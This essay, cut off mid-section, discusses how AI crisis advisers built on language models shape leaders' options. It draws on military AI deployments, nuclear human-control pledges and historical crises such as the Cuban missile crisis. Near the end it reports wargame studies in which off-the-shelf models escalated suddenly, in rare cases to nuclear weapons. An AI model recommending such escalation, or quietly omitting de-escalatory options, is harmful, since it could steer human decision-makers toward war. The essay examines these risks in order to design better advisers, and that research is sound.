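# Designing AI crisis advisers that surface de-escalatory options

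## What a crisis adviser does and where such systems are already used

A crisis adviser is an AI system that gives leaders or their staff analysis and possible actions during a crisis, while humans make the decisions. Scholars of international politics usually define a crisis as a situation in which leaders face a high threat to something they value, have little time to respond, and are uncertain about the facts or the other side's intentions. Time pressure and uncertainty make each other worse, because the information that would settle a doubt often arrives after the deadline. A particular danger in crises between states is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of the conflict. For example, a state that has been jamming radars may start bombing them, or the fighting may spread to a third country.

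An option is an action the leader could order now, specific enough to carry out, such as "send two destroyers to the strait tonight, with orders not to fire first." "Show resolve" is too vague to count. The option set is all the options before the leader at one moment. Options belong to the same family when they work in the same way, as a private letter and a secret telephone call do. If the staff offer five sizes of air strike, the set has five options but only one family.

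A de-escalatory option is one that its drafters expect to make a conflict less intense or less likely to grow. It may include conditions or a way for the opponent to save face. Such an option can still be the wrong choice. In Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), Stefan Heumann of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung gave the example of the 1938 Munich agreement, which looked de-escalatory but led to catastrophe. But leaders have to see a de-escalatory option before they can reject it for good reasons, and in some past crises the list of options had shrunk to variants of force before anyone weighed the others.

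### How a language model produces an answer

Software that drafts options in prose usually runs on a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers written instructions. The program splits the instructions into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then scores how well each token in its vocabulary would continue the text, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A page of advice takes several hundred draws.

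The formula contains a number called the temperature, written T, which the operator can often set. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a draft reads "The navy should" and only three words could follow: "escort" with a score of 2, "block" with 1 and "wait" with 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes them 87, 12 and just under 2 per cent, so the favourite nearly always wins. Raising it to 2 flattens them to about 51, 31 and 19 per cent, which gives unlikely words a better chance, foolish ones included.

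Each drawn word changes the scores for the next, so repeated runs, meaning a model's separate answers to the same question, differ. A draft that happens to begin with "block" goes on to describe a blockade, while another run describes an escort. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the word with the highest score and the runs are much more alike, though small rounding differences in the hardware can still make two of them differ.

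A staff officer who asks for a single answer will probably miss an option that turns up in 9 runs out of 100. Twenty independent runs would show it at least once about 85 per cent of the time. More runs cannot help with an option the model gives almost no probability.

### How options reach a leader

Leaders rarely write their own options. In a large government, analysts describe what has happened, planners propose responses, senior advisers debate them, and the leader receives those that remain, often three or four choices on a page. An AI system can be used at any of these stages, and at each one it can add, drop or reorder options.

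A system that analysts use may draft no options and still affect which ones planners consider. If it summarizes four hundred diplomatic cables and leaves out the one with a conciliatory hint, planners have no reason to draft a reply to that hint. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI used for nuclear early warning may detect a missile launch well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a real threat. If the system assesses the launch as an attack, planners have no reason to consider options suited to an accident or a test.

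Software can contribute most at the planning stage. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked industry for tools that would draft plans, run automated wargames (simulated conflicts) on them and compare their advantages and risks, as DefenseScoop reported in *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). Drafting adds options, simulation gives planners reasons to drop them, and comparison ranks them. Ranking gets the least attention, but in practice planners won't consider an option ranked fortieth.

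The evidence on AI at the senior advisers' table comes from a discussion exercise. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) gathered technology and regional experts around a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military actions and explained their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room. One compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table, which suggests that a junior analyst might find it hard to object. This was a single workshop about a system that did not exist, but the worry matches what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

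Finally, the order of options on the page influences the choice, even when the list is faithful, because people tend to fixate on the option they see first.

### Documented use in 2025 and 2026

No government has publicly described an AI system that advises a head of government in a crisis, but militaries use AI extensively at earlier stages. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intelligence reports in one display. The United States used it in the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, in which American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, by the White House's count.

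Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven identified the friendly unit best placed to hit a given target (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). He said it also generated courses of action (the military term for options) for strike units, covering the line of attack and the munitions. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can also sift libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible future courses of action (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026).

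Officials made those statements on the record, so there is little doubt that Maven produces options for strike units. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

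It is much less clear how commanders used the output. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war. Evidence about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, comes largely from press accounts, which differ. An unnamed source told CBS News, for *How the military is using AI in war*, that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports while people ran the targeting. Klare describes a larger role, in which the combined system could list targets and rank them by strategic importance. The difference between summarising and ranking matters a great deal for understanding how options form, but it is unclear from the public record which account is right. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Anthropic's models with those of other companies.

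The same uncertainty surrounds the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war, which killed more than 150 people. Some media reports blamed over-reliance on AI, among other failures. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause, and Central Command's preliminary assessment pointed to intelligence maps that still showed the school as part of a military base. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says AI tools were almost certainly involved in preparing the strike, but that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

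In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced Agent Network, a newer programme that goes beyond Maven's display. It is a set of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promised commanders clearly presented options "within seconds" and stated that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The announcement describes plans, and testing is still to come. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official outside the programme said that many Pentagon offices are deploying agents and that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

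Staff planning tools are a step further from combat. Thunderforge, which came out of the Defense Innovation Unit's request, went first to the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The Indo-Pacific command then prepared to use it in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. The Army's research laboratory has an experimental counterpart, COA-GPT, designed to cut planning from hours or days to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

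The only published figures comparing such tools with people come from the Air Force. In its 2025 DASH-2 experiment, staff and software had to work out how to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons. A general on the project told Breaking Defense that staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds (*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle faults, such as the wrong sensor for the weather. Results improved in the next round, DASH-3. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports that 97 per cent of the best software's options were viable, against 48 per cent for human planners, who took around 19 minutes. This compares the best of several machines with typical human performance, and the account comes from an Air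 Force public affairs office.

During DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is about 300 options per problem from each tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the effort, illustrated the benefit of many options to Henley with a bomber that can approach its target from several directions. This flexibility helps a commander, but not a leader who has yet to decide whether to attack, because every option was a way to carry out a strike.

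### Tools for diplomatic options

The people who commission these systems ask for speed and military effect. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office presents seven lead projects, including drone swarms, battle management and faster weapons development, and none has diplomatic options as its stated purpose. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives all staff general-purpose chatbots and had reached 1.5 million users by mid-2026, according to Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. Any of those users could ask for a negotiating proposal, though nobody has reported how often they do.

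Defence ministries can be expected to build defence tools, but problems arise if no other agency has good ones. Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that the agency that builds an AI adviser will gain influence in a crisis, because the system will reflect its developers' assumptions, and that the best-funded agencies will probably build the strongest systems. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, makes a similar point in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), saying that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. The headline claims more than the article supports, since former officials in it say the software largely did its job. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment offers a sharper criticism, saying that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that targeting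 systems do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success.

Foreign ministries use AI, mostly for routine work. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) lists speech drafting, sorting consular email, spotting early signs of conflict and simulating negotiations. Strategic Headwinds, a program from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, comes closest to generating diplomatic options. Its researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position in the Ukraine war, then used it to look for areas of agreement that could lead to a ceasefire. The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* reports that officials of the White House's National Security Council offered guidance in the program's early stages. The lab behind it had funding from the Pentagon's AI office.

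Strategic Headwinds serves negotiators in a war that has already lasted years, whereas a leader in the first hours of a crisis needs steps to order immediately, before any talks exist. Other projects are at an earlier stage. Harvard's Belfer Center demonstrated its own negotiation tools in April 2026. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, drew on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technologists and recommended beginning with a narrow pilot tool for simulating scenarios, which suggests that the field lacks mature products. Mediators at the workshop worried most about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. It is unknown whether any government has a classified system of this kind.

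### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made their firmest promises about AI on nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have declared that humans will keep control of nuclear use or have endorsed that principle. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements and includes none from Israel or North Korea. The strength of the wording varies. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", whereas Pakistan supported the principle and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

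Most of these formulas concern the decision itself. A president who chooses freely among three options satisfies them, even if software wrote all three and discarded a fourth. In their 2022 text, the United States, Britain and France also promised human involvement in "all actions critical to informing" a decision, as well as in executing it. The text does not specify whether a person must draft the options or may approve a machine's draft. The US Congress adopted a narrower version in its 2025 defence act, which protects human action only in the execution of the president's decisions.

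There are no agreed definitions or limits on how AI may assist nuclear operations, and the association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. In *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, the European Leadership Network proposes that, at minimum, decision-makers must know which assessments AI generated, be able to challenge the assumptions behind them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. These safeguards would help leaders question the options they are shown, but would not protect them if other options were left out.

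Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts thought an AI adviser could either raise alternatives that a hurried group had overlooked or draw the whole group towards its own view. Existing systems have shown that software can quickly generate many options of the same kind. The design problem is how to make such a system widen the range of options a leader considers.

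## What past advisory groups did with their options

Leaders had trouble with short lists of options long before software could suggest more. In a few crises, participants left enough documents or recordings for researchers to trace individual options from day to day, and three of these cases have shaped most thinking about how a list shrinks or grows. Scholars have since compared dozens of crises and run experiments with groups, and their findings support only some of the famous lessons.

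### July 1914

A Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on June 28, 1914, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) studied how leaders wrote about their choices as the pressure rose. Coders read diplomatic documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia and marked passages about time and about each state's alternatives. Holsti divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of documentation and compared those before July 29 with those after.

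In the last week, leaders wrote more about time and came to describe their own state as having few or no choices and their adversaries as free to choose. On July 28 the German Kaiser, Wilhelm II, thought that every reason for war had gone. Within days he wrote "Then I must mobilize too!" and told the Tsar that only Russia could still prevent disaster. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, believed that Germany could start mediation at the press of a button, while the Kaiser believed that Britain could calm everyone with a serious word to Paris and St Petersburg.

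Some of this was probably bargaining, since a leader who claims to have no choice leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid war. Holsti considered this and found that papers meant only for colleagues, such as the Kaiser's marginal notes, did not differ materially from the rest. A harder problem is that scholars drew many of their ideas from 1914 and then tested them on the same case. Levy and Vasquez warn about this circularity in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, and Holsti's own research group had studied the 1914 documents before. Comparing 1914 with a second crisis helps a little. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found that British and German newspapers and diplomats in 1914 increasingly exaggerated the other side's talk of power and understated their own. He did not find this pattern in American and Soviet newspapers during the Cuban missile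 crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully.

Leaders lost other options in 1914 because their staffs had not prepared them. Russian generals resisted mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone because they had no plan for it. "Once the moment is chosen, everything is settled; there is no going back," General Dobrorolski said of the mobilization plan. When the Kaiser tried at the last minute to send his army only to the east, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that "an army of a million cannot be improvised." The German staff had kept an eastern plan until 1913 and then stopped updating it. After the war, the former head of its railway section published a book arguing that he could have turned most of the army round. Whether or not he was right, the Kaiser could not check Moltke's answer that evening, so he could not tell whether the move was impossible or only unprepared.

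### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President John F. Kennedy had inherited the project, as the CIA was already training exiles during the 1960 election campaign, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis Legacies and Lessons*. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, warned him that cancelling would leave a "disposal problem", meaning more than a thousand armed and disappointed men who would talk about the operation. That made cancelling look risky, while the risks of the landing stayed vague.

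In March 1961 the CIA proposed a landing near the town of Trinidad. Kennedy thought it too conspicuous and asked for something quieter. A few days later the planners returned with three alternatives, and he chose the Bay of Pigs. The options he compared were all variations on one plan, to land the same brigade on a Cuban beach.

Other options existed inside the government but never reached Kennedy in usable form. Chester Bowles, the under secretary of state, wrote a memorandum against the invasion and gave it to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who filed it. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, asked to study whether Cubans would rise in support of the landing, but Rusk refused because the project was too secret. Senator William Fulbright did argue to Kennedy for containing Castro and living with the regime. But Fulbright was outside the administration, and no staff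 turned his idea into a plan with steps, costs and dates that Kennedy could compare with the landing.

Kennedy also believed he had a fallback option that no longer existed. The planners had told him that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape into the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. That was plausible when the landing was planned for Trinidad, at the foot of the Escambray range, but the Bay of Pigs was some eighty miles from those mountains, across a large swamp. Nobody made clear to him that moving the landing site had removed the fallback. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, judged the Bay of Pigs the best of the three new plans but still preferred Trinidad. An official inquiry found that their preference had apparently not reached the senior civilians.

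The psychologist Irving Janis made the episode the leading example of groupthink, his term for members of a close-knit group pressing one another to agree and no longer examining alternatives. The theory fits the silence of several doubters in the Cabinet Room, but it fits Rusk's handling of the memorandum less well, since that happened outside the room and was a matter of rank and secrecy. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, objects more generally that groupthink leaves out the politics around advisers.

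Kennedy at first drew a different lesson from the Bay of Pigs. In *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, he said the new Soviet missiles in Cuba showed that "the Bay of Pigs was really right", provided the government had carried it out properly. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that the current war plan called for a quarter of a million Americans to take the island, which the United States had tried to invade with 1,800 Cubans.

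### The Cuban missile crisis

Kennedy learned at 8:45 on the morning of October 16, 1962 that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and he met his advisers three hours later. He secretly taped the discussion, and the JFK Library has published much of the transcript. Rusk began with two options, a quick strike and a slower build-up in which Washington would rally the Organization of American States, send Castro a private message through the Canadian ambassador, and alert its allies and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

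Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara then set two premises, that any air strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire and that it also had to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear storage sites. He thought such a strike might kill two or three thousand Cubans. Most of the discussion after that was about the strike. Kennedy listed the options as an attack on the missile bases, a wider attack, and the wider attack with a blockade. His brother Robert, the attorney general, added an invasion. "We're certainly going to do number one," the president said near the end. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked whether they had "definitely decided against a political track", and someone, probably Taylor, replied that they would develop both.

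Taylor had been the first to propose a naval blockade that morning, to stop Moscow from replacing missiles destroyed in an air strike. Nobody had yet offered it as an alternative to bombing. At lunch Kennedy showed the photographs to Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, who urged him to explore a peaceful solution before any strike. That afternoon McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, spent the last forty minutes before the evening meeting outlining three courses of action. In Naftali and Zelikow's transcript, McNamara placed one of them between the political course and the military one. It combined open surveillance of Cuba, a blockade against further offensive weapons, and a threat to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba moved against the United States. He said it had major defects. Kennedy soon went back to listing air strikes and invasions, but the blockade was now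 a separate option, less than a day after Taylor had proposed it as a supplement to bombing.

The missile trade began even more modestly. Fifteen American Jupiter missiles stood in Turkey, near the Soviet border. On the first morning, Rusk mentioned the nuclear weapons there while explaining that Khrushchev might want Americans to learn what it was like to live near hostile missiles. Kennedy asked how many there were, but nobody suggested exchanging them then.

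### What the extra days allowed

McNamara guessed that the news would leak within about a week. Kennedy kept the circle small, which let him wait until October 22 to speak publicly. On October 17 Stevenson wrote to him that missile bases anywhere were open to negotiation. The next day Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued for the blockade, and Kennedy wondered aloud about offering to withdraw the missiles in Turkey to give Khrushchev a way out. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, compared a surprise air attack to Pearl Harbor, and Robert Kennedy pressed the same comparison. Tierney, who traced the analogy through the tapes, thinks it changed advisers' preferences, although he doubts that the two attacks were morally alike. Late that night the president dictated a note saying that opinion had shifted from the strike to the blockade.

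On October 19 the Joint Chiefs again pressed Kennedy for the strike. His civilian advisers split into groups, wrote out each course in detail and criticized one another's papers. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* record that the council met for more than two and a half hours the next afternoon and considered both the strike and the blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade.

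The extra days before a decision in the Cuban Missile Crisis may have helped partly by closing the military option, and not only by allowing more debate. Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note a CIA report that by October 19 two of the three medium-range sites were already operational. By McNamara's first premise, that a strike had to come before the sites were operational, the safe moment for one had passed or was passing. A strike on October 17 could also have gone far worse than McNamara estimated. Some 40,000 Soviet troops were on the island with short-range nuclear weapons, and nobody in the room knew it.

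Kim and Martín (2021), in *At the Brink of Nuclear War*, read the choice in a similar way. They followed Kennedy, Bundy, Taylor, Rusk and McNamara through the meetings from October 16 to 20 and concluded that each man's view of whether Moscow could feasibly retaliate with nuclear weapons was a crucial predictor of the policy he favoured. If they are right, good procedure helped only as far as it improved the advisers' estimates of that danger, though a study of five people in one crisis cannot settle this.

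The idea of a missile trade kept coming up. On October 20 Stevenson proposed giving up the Jupiters and the American naval base at Guantánamo. Kennedy sharply rejected leaving Guantánamo but accepted that Washington might have to remove its missiles from Turkey and Italy if the Russians raised the issue. On October 21, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council*, he preferred to frighten the United Nations delegates first. The United States could then consider supporting a resolution that called for withdrawing missiles from Cuba, Turkey and Italy.

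### The secret assurance

Kennedy announced the blockade on television on October 22 and called it a "quarantine," which made it sound less like an act of war. The next useful option came from U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, who asked Khrushchev on October 25 to keep his ships clear of the quarantine line for the sake of negotiations. Khrushchev agreed. The UN request let him do what he could hardly have done on American orders without looking weak. Welch and Blight consider this a vital service that the president's proclamation had failed to provide.

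On October 26 a letter from Khrushchev hinted that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day a second letter, which Moscow made public, also asked for the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey. Hours later a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy told his advisers that the exchange would look like a very fair trade to any reasonable outsider. Most of them opposed it, mainly because it would appear to sell out an ally under threat. The group decided to answer the first letter and ignore the second.

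Kennedy then took about eight of his advisers into the Oval Office. Rusk suggested that Robert Kennedy tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that there could be no public bargain but that the president meant to remove the Jupiter missiles anyway. At 7:45 that evening Robert Kennedy offered Dobrynin a public pledge not to invade Cuba, warned him of military action and gave him the private assurance about the missiles. Khrushchev's acceptance reached Washington at nine the next morning.

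The vice president, the CIA director, the treasury secretary and General Taylor sat through the day's debate but did not know about the assurance to the Soviets that American missiles would leave Turkey. Those who knew kept it secret for years, and Bundy did not describe the Oval Office meeting about it in print until 1988. Early insider accounts described a heroic president and his brother making the Soviets back down, and *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* says the public still sees the crisis that way.

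The tapes of the Cuban missile crisis suggest that wide debate did more to produce the blockade than the settlement, though teachers of decision-making often present the crisis as proof that such debate produces good choices. The blockade rose from an afterthought to the leading course because people kept arguing. On October 27 the wide group argued for hours and chose to ignore Khrushchev's second letter, which demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. A small group then agreed to that concession in a short private meeting. Secrecy helped make the concession acceptable, because NATO and American voters would not see a trade. But the small group's members had already heard the idea for more than a week, and the president had warmed to it early.

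### Procedure and outcome across many crises

A single crisis can't show whether good procedure leads to good results, because luck and the opponent also have a say. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, therefore compared 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. They checked each for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, from a list that Janis had drawn up with Leon Mann ten years earlier:

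- surveying too few alternatives
- surveying too few of the objectives at stake
- failing to examine the risks of the preferred course
- searching poorly for information
- reading the available information with a bias
- failing to reconsider alternatives after rejecting them
- failing to work out how to carry the choice through and what to do if it went wrong

Outside experts separately rated each crisis's outcome for American vital interests and for the level of international conflict. Crises with many symptoms tended to end worse on both.

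The first and sixth of the seven symptoms directly concern the range of options, but the study adds all seven together, so its results don't show how much a longer list of options contributes by itself. It is also uncertain whether the symptoms caused the bad outcomes, because a hard crisis might produce both sloppy meetings and a bad ending. Coders who read a history of the Bay of Pigs also know how it ended, which makes it easy to find fault with the planning.

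Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, argued that Herek and colleagues had relied on sources for the missile crisis, the best documented case in their sample, that looked incomplete in the light of new evidence. He also questioned their conclusions and their criteria for judging a process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, which covered only that crisis. Correcting one case out of 19 would not overturn a correlation, but the other 18 may have similar gaps, because their records were thinner and no tapes were yet available. Even in the missile crisis, a well-informed historian could miss the secret assurance for a quarter of a century.

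In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They coded the decision process from case studies and surveyed 21 foreign policy experts about the results. They separated three influences: the situation, including stress and shortage of time; the structure of the group; and how it processed information. Group structure and information processing were both associated with how well decisions served national interests and with the level of conflict. The situation mattered very little, either for the results or for how well the group handled information.

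This is encouraging for anyone building an adviser, because a designer cannot change stress or deadlines. But it is hard to reconcile with the missile crisis, where the extra days seem so important. Both could be true if time helps only groups that use it, but 31 cases are too few to test that. The study also shares the earlier one's weaknesses, since its coding again relies on histories written after the event.

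A later study, *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022), covers all the American cases in the International Crisis Behavior data, a standard catalogue of crises between states. It found that leaders' traits, the structure of their advisory system and the political context affected how much violence the United States used, after allowing for the balance of power and the setting of the conflict. Studies using three research designs have thus found an association between how a government organizes advice and what it does, though none was an experiment.

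### Hawkish advisers

Who gives the advice matters, as well as how they meet. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) collected the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and split them into 104,504 separate contributions by 1,134 speakers.

The researchers could not ask the people in the meetings how hawkish they were, meaning how ready to rely on force, so they estimated it. In Cold War surveys, members of the American foreign policy elite had answered fifteen questions about the use of force. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict those answers from facts such as party, education, military service and decade of birth, then applied it to everyone in the meetings. The measure has the great advantage of not depending on what a person said in the room, but it is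 crude, because two officers with similar careers get similar scores.

In a sample of 258 of these meetings, about one in three of the president's contributions asked for information or advice, and 64 per cent of the meetings contained some open disagreement. Hawkish advisers talked more about threats and violence and less about diplomacy and the adversary's point of view. The most hawkish speaker in an administration devoted a smaller share of words to diplomacy than the least hawkish, and the difference was about 73 per cent of the average share. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict.

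The decisions followed the same pattern. The researchers found 950 decisions aimed at adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. They weighted each adviser's hawkishness by how much that person spoke. The expected number of conflictual decisions in a meeting was more than three times as high with the most hawkish mix of voices as with the most dovish. The president's own hawkishness had no systematic relationship with the decisions, but this evidence is weak because the study covered only eight presidents.

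A president who wants a fight may invite hawks to the meeting, which could explain the effect. Jost and colleagues compared meetings within the same administration, where hawkishness varied at least five times as much as it did between administrations, and controlled for the topic on the agenda. The effect held inside and outside crises. These steps weaken the objection but don't remove it, since presidents can still choose whom to hear on a given day. In 1965, for example, Lyndon Johnson shut Vice President Hubert Humphrey out of discussions on Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation. The threefold figure compares the extremes of the data, so ordinary changes in who attends would have smaller effects.

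Saunders thinks a leader's experience affects whether advisers' biases are checked. She compares the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003, in which many of the same advisers served two presidents named Bush. In her account, the father knew enough foreign policy to spot what was missing from a proposal, while the son did not, and his advisers' biases went unchecked. Jost and colleagues looked for this effect in their meeting data and found that hawkish advisers influenced decisions at least as much under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones. They may disagree with Saunders less than it appears, because she is concerned with how well a government judges and reduces the risks of a war, while they count conflictual choices. Designers would be safer assuming that an experienced user will not automatically correct a slanted adviser.

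### Do groups correct individual bias?

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large online experiments that tested the common expectation that groups smooth out their members' errors. The experiments covered three biases that push people towards aggressive choices. People take bigger risks when they are losing. They assume that harm was deliberate, especially when it is severe. They also think less of an offer because their opponent made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation.

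Groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did. It made little difference whether one member had the final say or all had an equal voice. Diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones and were slightly more prone to disagreement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?*, Kertzer added that people's willingness to take risks when facing losses may grow when they decide together.

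These are the only experiments in this body of work, so they give the cleanest evidence about cause, but their conditions were also the least like a cabinet room. Ordinary people met briefly online, with no staff, no expertise and nothing at stake. More important here, the experiments measured how groups judge a situation or an offer, and a group could be just as biased in its judgement and still think of more options. The results undercut the claim that discussion makes people less hawkish, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps them think of more options.

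Reactive devaluation matters a good deal for de-escalatory options because they often consist of something the other side has asked for. The advisers who disliked the Jupiter trade on October 27 had good reasons to worry about Turkey and NATO. But several of them had heard a similar idea from Stevenson or the president a week earlier, and it is hard to know how much of their resistance came from seeing it in Khrushchev's letter.

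### What a designer can use

The best-supported procedural advice is to search widely and reconsider rejected options. Both items were on the list that Herek and colleagues used, and Schafer and Crichlow's results on information processing also support them, though all of this evidence is correlational. In software, this means recording each option raised, the reason it was dropped, and the facts behind that reason. When one of those facts changes, the system should bring the option back. Such a system would have brought back the Jupiter trade whenever Khrushchev's position shifted. It could also have warned Kennedy in March 1961 that moving the landing had cut the exiles off from the mountains.

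The meeting data are a strong reason to measure an AI adviser's bias before anyone relies on it. Jost and colleagues found that an adviser's influence was associated with their disposition and how much they talked. Software can produce far more text than any person in a meeting, so even a slight bias could have a large effect. Nobody has tested whether the human pattern holds for machines. However, developers could already apply the study's method of counting words about diplomacy, threat and the adversary's view to a model's drafts, with little effort.

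The evidence for adding more advisers is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Several copies of one model would probably share any bias the model has, and the experiments of Kertzer and colleagues give no reason to expect discussion to remove it. Methods that require people to disagree, such as devil's advocacy (an assigned critic) or multiple advocacy (a managed debate between advisers who really differ), have their own literature and need to be tested separately.

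During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that his advisers would speak freely, and his officials exchanged papers and criticized them. Both practices seem sensible, but no one can test whether they contributed to the good outcome. In *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Dobbs reports that some scholars doubt the case offers today's policymakers much guidance. The case does show that a workable middle course can be available on the first day and still take four more days for a leader to choose, which is a reason to present such courses to leaders early.

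The written record can mislead a model trained on it, because threats, speeches and troop movements become public at once, while private concessions may stay hidden for decades or forever. A language model that learned about the Cuban missile crisis mainly from popular accounts would more often read that Khrushchev simply backed down than that Kennedy also secretly agreed to remove Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Developers can correct for known cases by adding the later evidence. For crises whose private terms are still secret, they can only make sure the adviser considers private assurances even when the precedents it has read include none.

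## What current models advise in a crisis

A crisis adviser built on a language model starts with whatever advice that model already tends to give. Several research teams have measured these tendencies in off-the-shelf models, which have had no extra training for crisis work. Their results look contradictory. In one tournament, models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, but in an earlier experiment by the same researcher, models chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 answers. Much of the difference seems to come from the goals, scoring and lists of moves that the researchers gave the models, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing the set-up.

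### The first games

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five off-the-shelf models in charge of invented nations in simulations that began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. Few people had studied language models in wargames before then, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the experiment, *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). Later work, including *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), suggests that changing the prompt can reduce escalation.

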